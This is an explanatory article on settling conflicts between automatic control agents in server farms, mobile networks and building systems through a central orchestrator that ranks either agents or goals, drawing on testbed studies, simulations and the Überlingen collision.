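# Settling conflicts between autonomous agents with a central orchestrator and a priority order

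## What goes wrong when agents with separate goals share a system?

Data centres, mobile networks and other large technical systems use many automatic controllers at once. For example, one program adds servers when a website slows down, and another switches off idle servers. Engineers usually build and test such programs separately, and each may do well in its own tests. Problems start when the programs run together, because they act on the same machines.

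In this field, an *agent* is a program that observes a system and acts on it to serve one goal, called its *local objective*. One agent might aim to keep response times under 100 milliseconds, and another to use as little electricity as possible. A *shared variable* is a setting or resource that more than one agent changes or depends on, such as the number of servers switched on. One way to deal with interference between agents is to remove their direct access to the controls. Each agent then submits a *proposal*, which is an action or a target value, to a central *orchestrator* (some papers call it an arbiter or a coordinator) that decides what to carry out. When proposals clash, the orchestrator needs a rule for choosing between them. The simplest is a *priority order*, a ranking of the agents or their goals.

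Suppose two agents manage a pool of 100 servers without an orchestrator. The latency agent aims for quick responses from one service and controls that service's share of the pool. The energy agent aims for low electricity use and controls how many servers run in total. The service starts with half the pool, 50 servers, and responds too slowly, so the latency agent raises the service's share to 60 percent. With 60 servers the responses arrive on time, but each server idles more because the same work is spread over more machines. The energy agent treats the idle time as waste and shuts down 20 servers. The service now has 60 percent of 80 servers, or 48, which is fewer than it had at the start. Its responses become slower than they were originally, so the latency agent raises the share again and the cycle repeats, leaving fewer servers for everything else in the pool.

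Each agent works as intended, but their combination causes the fault. Spare capacity keeps a service fast when requests arrive in bursts, but it also uses electricity while idle. An engineer who audited either agent's log would find every step justified by that agent's objective, and neither agent measures anything that would reveal the conflict. In *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, Belter and Głąbowski (2026) describe the same pattern in telecommunications, where one program minimises computing cost while another minimises delay. Each decision is reasonable, but the service still gets worse. They note that researchers on multi-agent systems have long studied this effect, while telecom engineers are only beginning to recognise it.

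### Two energy-saving policies that waste energy

A system similar to the invented server pool above has run on real machines. Heo, Henriksson and colleagues (2007), in *Integrating Adaptive Components*, tested two energy-saving policies on a farm of 17 servers under TPC-W, a standard benchmark that imitates an online shop. The on/off policy switches off machines that the load does not require. Dynamic voltage scaling slows processors down when there is time to spare, since a slower processor draws less power. Each policy is efficient by itself, but together they conflicted and energy consumption rose.

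Abdelzaher, Diao and colleagues explain how the two policies conflict in *Introduction to Control Theory And Its Application to Computing Systems* (2008). Voltage scaling slows the processors, so each machine is busy more of the time and requests wait longer. The on/off policy responds to the longer waits by starting more machines. In their measurements, as the number of simulated shoppers grew, machines running both policies independently drew far more power than machines running either policy alone.

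Many slow machines can draw more power than a few fast ones, even though slowing a processor saves so much. In the power model that Abdelzaher and colleagues use, a machine running at frequency *f* draws *A·f^p + B*, where *p* is between 2.5 and 3 and *B* is a fixed amount drawn at any speed. Suppose that *p* is 3 and that each term is one unit at full speed. Ten machines at full speed then draw 20 units. Twenty machines at half speed do the same amount of work and draw 20 × (0.125 + 1) = 22.5. The voltage-scaling policy takes into account the saving in the first term, but no policy takes into account the fixed power drawn by the ten extra machines.

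Heo and colleagues resolved the conflict by having a single controller choose both the speed and the number of machines, looking for the lowest total power that kept delay within its bound. This cut energy use by more than half when the workload was not high, so the two mechanisms can coexist. *On Combining Two Server Control Policies for Energy Efficiency* (2025) cites a similar result by Badian-Pessot, Down and Lewis for one server, where a single policy sets speed and power state from the same information. For the kind of cost function they study, some best policy has one of two forms. Either the server never switches off and works faster as the queue grows, or it switches off when idle, waits until a certain number of jobs has gathered, and then speeds up with the queue.

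But joint design of this kind requires someone to write down a common objective and a usable model of the machines, and to be free to rebuild the agents around them. An orchestrator with a priority order is for people who cannot do that, typically because the agents come from different suppliers.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflict

That situation is most common in mobile networks, and most experiments with orchestrators come from there. *O-RAN* (Open Radio Access Network) is an architecture that lets an operator build the radio part of its network with components from several vendors. Its control programs run on two *controllers*. The near-real-time controller hosts *xApps*, which act on timescales of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. The non-real-time controller hosts *rApps*, which act more slowly and supply policies for the xApps. Both xApps and rApps are agents in the sense above.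 A base station allocates its radio capacity in *resource blocks*, small units of frequency and time. A *slice* is a portion of the network reserved for one class of service, and a *service target* is a level of performance, such as a minimum data rate, that the operator has promised to a user or a slice.

In a *direct conflict*, agents set the same variable to different values. *COMIX* (Giannopoulos, Spantideas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one xApp that raises transmission power to improve data rates while another lowers it to save energy. In an *indirect conflict*, agents set different variables that affect the same measure. An xApp that optimises handovers, the passing of phones from one cell to the next, may use up capacity in a neighbouring cell that another xApp manages. The server farm is another example, since processor speed and machine count are separate settings that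 both affect the delay. An *implicit conflict* is interference that appears only when the system is running. For example, an xApp that favours low latency gradually disrupts another's load balancing, although nothing in their specifications connects the two.

Direct conflicts are easy to find before deployment. The detector in COMIX compares the lists of settings that the xApps control, and any setting on two lists is a direct conflict. To find indirect conflicts, it also needs a table with a row for each setting, a column for each performance measure, and a 1 wherever the setting affects the measure. If two xApps control settings with a 1 in the same column, they may interfere, and the detector can flag them before deployment.

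Detection depends on the quality of that table. Giannopoulos and colleagues describe a case with four xApps in which the fourth xApp's setting affects a measure that matters to the second, but nobody has entered this in the table, so the detector lets the fourth xApp's actions through. Later the measure drops unexpectedly and triggers an alarm. Someone corrects the table, and from then on the detector treats the pair as an ordinary indirect conflict. Whether a conflict counts as "implicit" or indirect therefore depends at least as much on what the operator knows as on the agents.

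A table of ones and zeros also leaves out the direction of each effect. Abdelzaher (2008), in *Energy Management and Adaptive Behavior*, draws the effects as a graph of arrows. An arrow has a plus sign if cause and effect move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. Multiplying the signs around a closed loop gives the sign of the loop. A negative loop counteracts a change, and a positive loop amplifies it. His example combines voltage scaling with admission control, a policy that turns requests away when a server becomes slow. When the server is lightly loaded, voltage scaling lowers its speed, which increases delay. Admission control then lets in fewer requests, so the load falls and voltage scaling lowers the speed again. Each policy's own loop is negative, but the loop that runs through both has two minus signs and two plus signs, so it is positive and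 the server does less and less work.

An engineer can run this check on paper before connecting anything, but it isn't a complete test. The combined loop for the on/off and voltage-scaling policies is negative, yet Abdelzaher still marks the pair as potentially unstable because both policies act on the same delay.

Trial runs catch some conflicts that analysis misses. Adamczyk (2023), in *Challenges for conflict mitigation in O-RAN's RAN Intelligent Controllers*, proposes running every new xApp or rApp in a laboratory or a simulated copy of the network first. The operator can then reject it, rearrange the existing applications, or knowingly accept the drawbacks. Adamczyk thinks operators should prevent most conflicts this way, but expects new ones to emerge in large deployments. Heo (2011), in *Performance composability*, gives two reasons: undocumented behaviour may appear only in rare circumstances,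 and a routine software update can make a previously correct model wrong. In one of his cases, an admission controller clashed with a protective mechanism inside the Linux operating system, which few people would have listed as an agent. He proposes a monitor that looks for self-reinforcing loops at run time, disconnects the component responsible, and substitutes a cautious fixed setting until further notice.

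### Counting conflicts on a testbed

Few groups have measured these conflicts on physical equipment. Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, list two earlier testbed studies, one with a single phone and one with three, that covered only direct conflicts. Their own experiment ran two xApps, which worked at different levels of detail, on a single 5G cell with five ordinary smartphones in three slices.

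The slicing xApp divided the cell's resource blocks among the slices, starting from 34, 33 and 33 percent. About every 3.7 seconds it compared each slice's use with its starting share. If a slice used less than half of that share, the xApp moved a quarter of the share into a pool. If a slice used all of its share or more, the xApp gave it five extra percentage points from the pool, if the pool held that much. The xApp did well by its own measure, reducing unmet demand by 12 to 33 percent compared with the fixed split replayed on the same traffic.

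The scheduling xApp worked on individual phones, guaranteeing one phone in each slice at least 40 percent of the cell's blocks. The two xApps are compatible only if no phone's guarantee exceeds its slice's allocation and the guarantees total no more than 100 percent. Sinha and colleagues ran both xApps for 276 cycles, about 17 minutes, without resolving conflicts, while a detector read the commands.

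| Kind of conflict | Condition in the detector | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A phone's floor exceeds its slice's allocation | 147 |
| Indirect | The floors add up to more than the whole cell | 49 |
| Implicit | A slice's allocation changes at least four times within the detector's time window | 11 |

These counts follow from the chosen settings and the detector's 20-second pause, so they don't measure how often independently built xApps would collide in an operator's network. The slicing xApp could allocate at most 34 + 5 = 39 percent, so a floor of 40 percent broke the first condition every time. Three such floors add up to 120 percent, which broke the second condition every time. The scheduling xApp issued its floors 69 times, but the detector ignored repeats within 20 seconds, which left 49 rounds with three direct conflicts and one indirect conflict in each.

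The 11 implicit episodes are even weaker evidence. Fluctuating traffic can push a slice back and forth across a threshold without a second xApp, and Sinha and colleagues do not claim that interaction caused the changes. They also did not measure what happened to the phones' connections. Some of the conflicts may have done no harm. Slices used more than their configured maximum in 13 percent of readings in one stretch of the run and 39 percent in another, so the base station applied the maximum as a rough share rather than a hard limit.

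The experiment shows only that two sensible programs can send real equipment commands that cannot all be in effect at once, and that a detector can identify the conflict from the commands alone. Both findings are still useful to anyone building an orchestrator.

### The orchestrator's cycle

An orchestrator makes a decision about each command before it reaches the equipment. The designs by Adamczyk and by Giannopoulos and colleagues have different parts, but a priority-based orchestrator of this type follows five steps.

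1. **Collect proposals.** Agents send their intended actions to the orchestrator instead of to the equipment. Adamczyk's name for this arrangement is conflict avoidance mode.
2. **Check hard limits.** A *hard limit* is a constraint that no proposal and no priority can override, such as the maximum transmission power of a radio unit. The orchestrator rejects or trims any proposal that would break one.
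3. **Detect conflict.** The orchestrator compares the remaining proposals with one another, using the lists and tables described above. Proposals that conflict with nothing go straight to execution. A conflict missing from the tables goes through as well.
4. **Resolve by priority.** The orchestrator applies its ranking to the proposals that clash. The resolver in COMIX can also decide by service targets or fairness, and it can try the candidate actions on a simulated copy of the network before choosing.
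5. **Execute and report back.** The orchestrator carries out the chosen action and makes the result available to the agents. An agent that receives no report cannot distinguish a rejected proposal from an action that had no effect, and may simply submit a larger one. The measurements also go back to the detector, where an unexpected drop may point to a gap in its tables.

The testbed figures show how much depends on the fourth step. The system can meet any one of the 40 percent floors, but not all three at once. If the slicing xApp ranks higher, the floors shrink to fit the slices, which are 34, 33 and 33 percent at the starting split. If the scheduling xApp ranks higher, two phones can get 40 percent each, which leaves 20 percent for the third. Ranking the two xApps doesn't determine which phone should get the smaller share.

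## How does an orchestrator decide by ranking the agents?

An *agent ranking* is a priority order over agents. When two proposals conflict, the orchestrator carries out the one from the higher-ranked agent, whatever the proposals contain. The operator sets the order beforehand, usually by how critical each agent's job is. The orchestrator only has to determine which agent sent each proposal and whether two proposals overlap. It doesn't need a model of the system or access to any agent's internals.

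### Overlap in space and time

Two proposals can clash only if they concern the same part of the system over the same period. Adamczyk's doctoral thesis, *Conflict Mitigation in Open Radio Access Networks* (2025), describes how an orchestrator checks for this. Each command that reaches the orchestrator includes the name of the xApp that sent it, the setting and its new value, the cell, the time, and how long the change should hold. The orchestrator compares the command with a record of all commands still in force.

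In Adamczyk's example, one xApp sets a cell's transmission power to 34, and a tenth of a second later another xApp requests 32 for the same cell. This is a direct conflict because both commands change the same setting in the same cell and the earlier one has not expired. For indirect conflicts, a table like the one in COMIX groups settings by what they influence. Transmission power, antenna tilt and handover offset form one group because each affects where handovers happen. A new power command therefore conflicts indirectly with a recent offset command for the same cell.

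For implicit conflicts, the orchestrator counts how often a combination of commands comes shortly before a drop in performance, and treats the combination as a conflict once the count passes a threshold. Adamczyk accepts that these conflicts will do some harm to the network before the orchestrator detects them.

When the orchestrator detects a conflict, it compares the ranks of the two agents. If the new command comes from the lower-ranked agent, the orchestrator rejects it and the cell keeps its setting. If it comes from the higher-ranked agent, its value replaces the one in force, and the lower-ranked agent loses a change it had already made. In a variant that Adamczyk calls prioritisation with *cooldown*, the orchestrator rejects the lower-ranked command and then blocks everything else the same xApp sends for that cell during a set period, which was ten seconds in his tests. The xApp can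 still act on other cells.

The extent of an overlap is harder to determine, because tilting one antenna changes reception in the neighbouring cells, and the effect takes time to appear in the measurements. Bandh (2013), in *Coordination of autonomic function execution in Self-Organizing Networks*, therefore gives each agent an *impact area* and an *impact time*, and adds a safety margin to the area. An operator who sets these too small will miss conflicts, but setting them too large makes agents wait for others they would never have interfered with.

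### Coordinators in 4G networks

Operators of 4G networks faced this problem before O-RAN existed. They wanted *self-organising networks*, in which separate programs called SON functions would configure and tune cells and repair faults without staff. Each SON function is an agent in the sense used here. *The SOCRATES SON-Function Coordination Concept* (Bandh, 2011) credits SOCRATES, a research project the European Union funded from 2008 to 2010, with first recognising that such functions need coordination.

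The SOCRATES researchers planned an arbiter that would do much more than apply a ranking. It would predict the effect of each requested change, compare it with the operator's targets for the cell, and then accept, reject or adapt the request. A function could lock a setting while it measured the result of its change. It could also subscribe to a setting and object to other changes before they were made.

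Bandh doubted that this would work at scale. The arbiter would have to repeat predictions that the functions had already made. Networks might also run thousands of functions, and someone would have to revise the arbiter whenever a new one was added. As far as he could tell, the project had implemented only a small part of the design, which checked a cell's past load before a change.

His own coordinator accepts or rejects each request using only the priority of the function, the target cell and its neighbours, the timing, and any earlier changes that still have an effect. *An Integrated SON Experimental System for Self-Optimization and SON Coordination* (Bandh, Sanneck and Romeikat, 2012) describes a test of it on a simulated 4G network. One function adjusted the tilt of the antennas and another adjusted their transmission power. Both were meant to cover the whole area while making good use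 of capacity, and the network started with poor settings that left a hole in the coverage.

Without coordination, the cells around the hole kept changing their tilt and had only begun to settle by the end of the 30 simulation steps. Average throughput, the rate at which the cells delivered data, fell below its starting value. The number of *link failures*, in which a phone loses its radio connection, fluctuated before levelling off lower than it began.

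With coordination, the functions could make changes only in every second step. Tilt changes came first and ended after about ten steps, and then power changes could follow. Bandh and colleagues report that throughput rose and link failures fell, both significantly, but they show this as curves and give no numbers.

The experiment is better evidence for coordination in general than for this priority order. The coordinator slowed the functions down and kept them apart in time, and either effect alone might have produced the gain. The experiment also had no run in which power changes came first.

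### Which agent should win?

Adamczyk compared what happens when different xApps win a conflict, using two that both influence handovers. The *robustness* xApp is designed to prevent link failures and *ping-pong handovers*, in which a phone moves to a neighbouring cell and soon moves back. It sets how much stronger the neighbour's signal must be, and for how long, before a phone moves. The *load-balancing* xApp sets an offset for each cell that makes phones more likely to leave crowded cells. The conflict is indirect because the xApps change different settings that affect the same handovers.

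He simulated eight 5G base stations in a circle of 450 metres' radius, with 58, 77 or 101 moving phones. For each number of phones he ran every rule 16 times from different starting positions. Each run lasted 1,000 seconds, and he discarded the first 200. He scored the remainder with a penalty:

penalty = 0.05 × ping-pong handovers + 0.40 × link failures + 0.40 × blocked calls

Ping-pong handovers have a low weight because they waste capacity without interrupting service. These are the average penalties, where lower is better:

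| Rule | 58 phones | 77 phones | 101 phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness wins, with cooldown | 292.8 | 413.4 | 570.4 |
| Robustness wins | 307.4 | 422.6 | 584.0 |
| No mitigation | 302.8 | 426.2 | 583.2 |
| Load balancing wins | 307.1 | 426.3 | 586.4 |
| Load balancing wins, with cooldown | 333.8 | 445.1 | 601.2 |

Plain ranking made almost no difference. Whichever xApp won, the penalty stayed within about 1.5 percent of the penalty with no mitigation, and was mostly higher. This is probably because both xApps act every second. The loser can resend its command almost at once, and the command succeeds as soon as the winner's has expired.

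The cooldown closes that gap, which makes the choice of winner matter. The penalty fell by 2 to 3 percent when robustness had top priority, but rose by 3 to 10 percent when load balancing did. An operator who picks the wrong winner and firmly enforces that choice does worse than one who leaves the xApps' conflicts unresolved. Adamczyk reaches the same conclusion and sees it as a reason to look beyond fixed rules. The averages have no error margins, so the smallest differences in the table may be chance.

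The penalty also hides which kind of fault each winner causes. Adamczyk breaks it down for a single run with 77 phones:

| Rule | Ping-pong handovers | Link failures | Blocked calls | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 4,346 | 506 | 77 | 450.5 |
| Robustness wins | 4,362 | 448 | 85 | 431.3 |
| Load balancing wins | 4,618 | 516 | 74 | 466.9 |
| Learned resolver | 3,856 | 507 | 59 | 419.2 |

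Giving priority to robustness prevented 58 link failures but added eight blocked calls. It did not reduce ping-pong handovers, although the robustness xApp is also meant to do that. Giving priority to load balancing prevented three blocked calls but added ten link failures and 272 ping-pong handovers. Which xApp should get priority therefore depends on how an operator weights these problems. In this run, load balancing would be the better choice only if the operator counted a blocked call as more than about nine times as bad as a link failure.

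The last row shows results for a neural network that Adamczyk trained by trial and error, rewarding it for reducing the three kinds of fault. For each conflict, the network can let the command through, reject it with a ten-second cooldown, or move the requested value up or down by one step. In a separate set of 36 runs for each number of phones, its average penalty was 1.9 percent higher than the best ranking's with 58 phones, 2.4 percent lower with 77, and 3.3 percent lower with 101.

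These figures overstate how well the learned resolver would perform in a real network, where it could not train in advance on the next quarter of an hour. Before each test, Adamczyk trained it for 10,000 simulated seconds on the same scenario, then reset the simulation to the same starting state.

In the run shown in the table, the learned resolver rejected every conflicting command in nearly 64 percent of the 926 conflicts. During conflicts, it always refused changes to the load-balancing offset. It either refused the robustness xApp's changes or raised the requested value by one step, which made phones slower to change cells. Much of its advantage in that run seems to have come from leaving the settings unchanged, which a ranking cannot do because one of the two agents always wins.

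The finding more likely to apply to other systems is that engineers need to test the obvious winner against doing nothing. The comparison between these two xApps doesn't show which agent should win in a data centre or a factory.

### A trial with three phones

Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, moved the framework from simulation to real radio equipment, with one 5G cell and three Samsung phones. They used plain ranking, without a cooldown, on a direct conflict between two xApps that each divided the cell's resource blocks between two slices every ten seconds. The higher-ranked xApp favoured slice A in proportion to its number of phones, and the other always split the blocks evenly.

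The two xApps computed the same split while each slice had one phone. When a third phone joined slice A, the first xApp averaged that slice's share of the phones with an even split, (2/3 + 1/2)/2, which gave about 58 percent. The second still computed 50 percent. Without arbitration, the cell followed whichever command arrived last.

| | No mitigation | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Mean throughput per phone (Mbit/s) | 14.16 | 15.05 |
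| Average standard deviation over time (Mbit/s) | 2.96 | 0.65 |

Each column summarises ten runs. The ranking cut the variation by 78 percent. This result is solid, because even the steadiest run without arbitration varied more than the least steady run with it. In one run without arbitration, a phone's data rate swung between about 10 and 24 Mbit/s.

The gain in mean throughput is much less certain. The averages of single runs ranged from 12.0 to 17.4 Mbit/s without the ranking and from 10.7 to 17.6 Mbit/s with it, so a difference of 0.9 Mbit/s could easily be due to chance. Sultana and colleagues claim only that the mechanism did not harm total throughput.

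The alternation stopped because the same option won every time. It would also have stopped if the even split had always won, so the result should hold in any system where two programs keep overwriting one setting. The trial does not show that favoring slice A was the right choice. The published averages combine all three phones, so they do not show what the phone in slice B lost.

This also explains why plain ranking worked on the testbed and failed in the simulation. On the testbed, both xApps sent a new command for the same setting every ten seconds, and the orchestrator could keep the winner's value in place. In the simulation, the loser controlled a different setting and could change it in any gap between the winner's commands.

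### Sixteen levels in a building

Buildings have used this kind of ranking for years. BACnet is a communication standard for heating, ventilation, lighting and similar equipment. The OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* explains that a timetable program, the building's manager and a visiting technician may all try to control the same device. BACnet therefore gives important outputs, such as the state of a fan or the position of a valve, a *priority array* with 16 slots, where level 1 is the highest priority.

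Chipkin's *What is a BACnet priority array?* lists the uses that the standard assigns to the levels. Level 1 is for manual life-safety commands, such as those a firefighter might give, and level 2 is for automatic ones. Level 5 protects critical equipment, level 6 enforces minimum running and resting times, and level 8 is for a human operator. The developer can assign most of the others.

A program issues a command by writing a value and a level, and the value goes into the slot for that level. The device uses the value in the highest-priority slot that is filled. To withdraw a command, the program writes an empty value, called NULL, to its slot, and the next filled level takes over. If all 16 slots are empty, the device uses a preset default. A command without a level goes to level 16, according to Beckhoff's *Command prioritization*.

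Unlike Adamczyk's orchestrator, the array keeps the losing commands. A rejected xApp has to resend its request, whereas a BACnet command stays in its slot and takes effect as soon as the levels above it are empty. This makes it simple to hand back control, but lets old commands linger. If a technician switches off a fan to replace a belt, for example, products from Schneider Electric write that forced value to level 8 by default, and ordinary commands to level 16.

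| Event | Level 8 | Level 16 | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday morning: the timetable switches the fan on | empty | on | on |
| The technician forces it off and later goes home | off | on | off |
| Monday evening: the timetable switches it off | off | off | off |
| Tuesday morning: the timetable switches it on | off | on | **off** |
| Somebody clears level 8 | empty | on | on |

On Tuesday the timetable program works correctly and its command reaches the device, yet the fan stays off. It will stay off every day until somebody clears level 8 in the array. If there were a second forgotten command between level 8 and the timetable's level, clearing level 8 would put that command in control instead of the timetable. Siemens similarly warns its users that when level 4 holds a value, they must release levels 4 to 7 before a command at level 8 can take effect.

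Commands in Adamczyk's framework avoid this fault because each one expires after a set period. A manual override with a time limit would also solve the technician's problem, as long as the job is finished before the override expires.

The array settles conflicts only between levels. Each level has a single slot, so two programs that write to the same level overwrite each other, and unconfigured programs all write to level 16. Programs also overwrite each other on properties for which the device has no priority array, where "the last write wins" (Chipkin, *Changing the BACnet Present Value*). The testbed behaved the same way before the ranking.

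### When nobody has settled the order

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau BFU, traces the collision partly to the lack of a priority order between the air traffic controller in Zurich and TCAS, a collision warning system on board each aircraft. When two aircraft come too close, their TCAS units coordinate their instructions so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

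Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet on crossing paths. The controller noticed late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev's crew to descend, which they began to do. Seven seconds after he began his instruction, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew, who had no instruction from the controller, obeyed. In the Tupolev, a copilot pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who knew nothing of the TCAS orders, repeated his instruction. Both aircraft kept descending and collided.

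The planes collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Either authority alone would have prevented the accident. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would still have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an account of the accident, quotes another passage of the report, according to which the planes would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS.

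The Tupolev's crew broke a clear rule when they continued to descend, because their operations manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS order. But the same manual described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions, and it gave no clear directive for when the controller and TCAS contradict each other. International rules left the choice to the pilot, and the manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control. The investigators named these incomplete and partly contradictory rules as a systemic cause, along with the air navigation company's practice of leaving one controller alone at night.

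In October 2002 the bureau recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. According to MiGFlug, the International Civil Aviation Organization gave TCAS precedence in November 2003. TCAS issues an instruction only after normal separation has failed, so if it ranked below the controller, crews would ignore it in the situations it exists for. The same reasoning applies to other safety systems.

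The Überlingen case shows that everyone who applies a ranking has to use the same one, although people made the decisions there, so it isn't evidence about software. Two orchestrators that control neighbouring parts of one system could repeat the mistake if their rankings differ. Adamczyk's design lets neighbouring controllers share their command records, but he leaves the delays in sharing them to later work.

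### What a ranking leaves out

An agent ranking does not reflect how much each side stands to lose. Suppose two agents both set the number of running servers in a pool, and the latency agent proposes 80 while the energy agent proposes 60. On a quiet night, running 60 servers might slow responses by two milliseconds, which no customer would notice. During the evening peak, it might double the response time. The proposals are identical on both occasions, so the orchestrator chooses the same number. The operator therefore pays for 20 unnecessary servers all night if latency ranks first, or customers wait every evening if energy does.

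An orchestrator that ranks agents also chooses only among the proposals it receives. During the peak, 70 servers might be enough to keep responses within their limit while saving half the electricity at stake. Neither agent proposed 70, so the orchestrator cannot choose it. Likewise, slice A on the testbed could get either 58 or 50 percent of the blocks, but nothing in between.

Adamczyk's learned resolver gives a rough idea of how much these omissions matter, since it could consider the state of the network, adjust a value by one step, or reject both agents' requests. It outperformed the best ranking by about 3 percent at most, even when trained on the test scenario. But he had found the best ranking by trying both, and a single step leaves little room for compromise. To search more widely, an orchestrator needs to estimate how each possible value would affect each goal, and then rank the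 goals instead of the agents.

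## How does an orchestrator decide by ranking the goals?

A *goal ranking* is a priority order over goals. The orchestrator considers every action available to it, including actions that no agent proposed, and estimates how far each one would miss each goal's target. This distance, the *shortfall*, is zero when an action meets the target, so an action gets no credit for exceeding it. The orchestrator then picks the action whose shortfalls are best under the operator's order.

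### Strict order

An order is *strict*, or *lexicographic*, if no gain on a lower goal can justify any loss on a higher one. Dictionaries sort words this way, comparing the second letters only when the first letters are the same.

Suppose latency ranks first, throughput second and energy third, and the orchestrator can choose between three actions with these shortfalls:

| Action | Latency (ms) | Throughput (Mbps) | Energy (W) |
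|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The orchestrator starts with latency. A and B meet the latency target and C misses it, so the orchestrator eliminates C. B misses the throughput target by less than A does, so the orchestrator chooses B without comparing energy.

Ranking the agents can give a different result. If the latency agent ranks first and has proposed A, the orchestrator carries out A. B would meet the latency target just as well and deliver 4 Mbps more, but the latency agent doesn't measure throughput, so it has no basis for proposing B over A.

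When there is a continuous range of actions, the orchestrator solves one optimisation problem per goal. Write V₁(a), V₂(a) and so on for the shortfalls of action *a*, in order of priority:

- v₁* = the smallest V₁(a) among all permitted actions
- v₂* = the smallest V₂(a) among permitted actions with V₁(a) = v₁*
- v₃* = the smallest V₃(a) among permitted actions with V₁(a) = v₁* and V₂(a) = v₂*

The sequence continues to the last goal. Each problem includes a constraint from every earlier one, so the whole calculation requires a lot of computation, according to *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026).

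If some action meets every target, all these minima are zero and the order of the goals makes no difference. When agents are ranked instead, the order can still matter. *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN* (2026) describes a test in which two agents shared control of one network setting while their throughput objectives moved further apart. Up to a separation of 17 Mbps, some settings satisfied both agents, and letting both act freely kept the deviation from the service targets below 0.2 percent. Ranking the agents suppressed one of them and violated its target, even though some settings would have satisfied both.

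### Tolerance

In the example, strict order seems to give up a lot for a small gain. Action B has one millisecond less latency than C, but it delivers 2 Mbps less and overshoots the energy target by 9 watts. The choice is also fragile. The orchestrator would still choose B if C missed the latency target by only a hundredth of a millisecond, but would switch to C if C just met it, so noise in the latency measurements could change the choice.

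A *tolerance* is a small loss on a higher goal that the orchestrator accepts for the sake of lower ones. The condition V₁(a) = v₁* becomes V₁(a) ≤ v₁* + ε₁, where ε₁ is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1 ms on latency, all three actions pass the first step. The orchestrator then chooses C in the second step because it has no throughput shortfall.

Adding up the three shortfalls with equal weights also favours C, whose total is 1 against 6 for A and 11 for B. But that result depends on the units. If the operator measured latency in microseconds, C's total would be 1,000 and A would win. C would still come first in the ranking with a tolerance, because the tolerance of 1 ms would become 1,000 microseconds.

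*A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) makes a similar case for ranking over weighting. In machine learning, most people agree that a model's accuracy matters more than its small size, but they would struggle to justify weights of 0.8 and 0.2 over 0.67 and 0.33. Ranking still requires someone to choose a tolerance, and that choice can change the result. In the example, a tolerance of 0.9 ms gives B and one of 1 ms gives C.

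The choice also depends on what the tolerance is measured from. Suppose actions X, Y and Z have latency shortfalls of 0, 1 and 2 ms and throughput shortfalls of 4, 2 and 0 Mbps. If the orchestrator compares them in pairs and treats a latency difference of up to 1 ms as a tie, Y beats X and Z beats Y on throughput, but X beats Z on latency, so no action wins. The formula above avoids this circle because it compares every action with the lowest achievable latency shortfall, here 0 ms, which rules out Z and leaves Y as the winner. The choice can still depend on an action that loses. Without X, the lowest achievable latency shortfall would be 1 ms, and Z would win.

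### Why not use very large weights?

Engineers often imitate a strict order with a weighted sum that gives each higher goal a much larger weight. This needs one optimisation instead of several. In the example, weights of 16, 3 and 1 give totals of 18 for A, 15 for B and 16 for C, so B wins with the lowest total, as it does under the strict order. But if C missed the latency target by only half a millisecond, its total would fall to 8 and C would win. Latency would then need a weight above 30 for B to win.

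*Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) works out when a weighted sum gives exactly the same answer as a strict order. This depends largely on whether the penalty grows in proportion to the shortfall or to its square. Suppose that accepting a latency shortfall of *x* ms reduces the throughput shortfall from 5 to 5 − *x* Mbps. With a weight *w* on latency and a proportional penalty, the total penalty is *wx* + 5 − *x*, which is smallest at *x* = 0 for any weight above 1. If the latency shortfall is squared, the total is *wx*² + 5 − *x*, which is smallest at *x* = 1/(2*w*), so a larger weight reduces the latency shortfall but no finite weight removes it.

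Even with proportional penalties, the right weights keep changing. Hajieghrary and colleagues tested their method on simulated driving, with rules for safety, traffic law and comfort, in that order of priority. Weights that reproduced the strict order at one time step typically failed to do so at the next. An orchestrator that has to follow the order exactly is therefore better off solving the problems one after another, if it has time.

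### How xTRUCE arbitrates

In *xTRUCE*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an orchestrator of this kind for mobile networks. They designed it for language-model agents and tried it with live ones, but the agents in their safety, overload and timing experiments followed fixed rules.

An agent in xTRUCE cannot ask for a particular setting. It submits targets, such as 3 Mbps for a certain user, and the orchestrator works out the settings. Each decision has to respect three layers of constraints:

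1. **Physical limits**, such as the total power a cell can transmit.
2. **Operator rules**, such as a minimum data rate for certain *protected users*, or a cap on how much a setting may change from one decision to the next. Only the operator can alter these.
3. **The agents' targets**, which the orchestrator may relax.

The first two layers are hard limits that together define a set of safe actions. The third determines which safe action the orchestrator prefers. An agent marks each of its targets as "hard" or "soft". The orchestrator can relax even the "hard" targets, but unlike soft targets, they have a rank, which the operator assigns and no agent can change.

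Several targets can share a rank. For each rank, or *class*, xTRUCE combines the shortfalls into one number:

V = β₁s₁² + β₂s₂² + …

Here *s* is the shortfall of a target and β is a weight that the operator chooses. The weights matter only between targets of the same class, so no weight can make a lower class take priority over a higher one. Squaring the shortfalls favors spreading the loss across users. With equal weights, a shortfall of 6 Mbps for one user counts as 36, while a shortfall of 3 Mbps for each of two users counts as 18 in total.

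The first stage of arbitration minimises these numbers in strict order, from the highest class down. Many actions often achieve the same minima, so a second stage chooses among them. It minimises the squared shortfalls of the soft targets plus a penalty for changing the settings, while keeping every class within a tolerance of its first-stage minimum.

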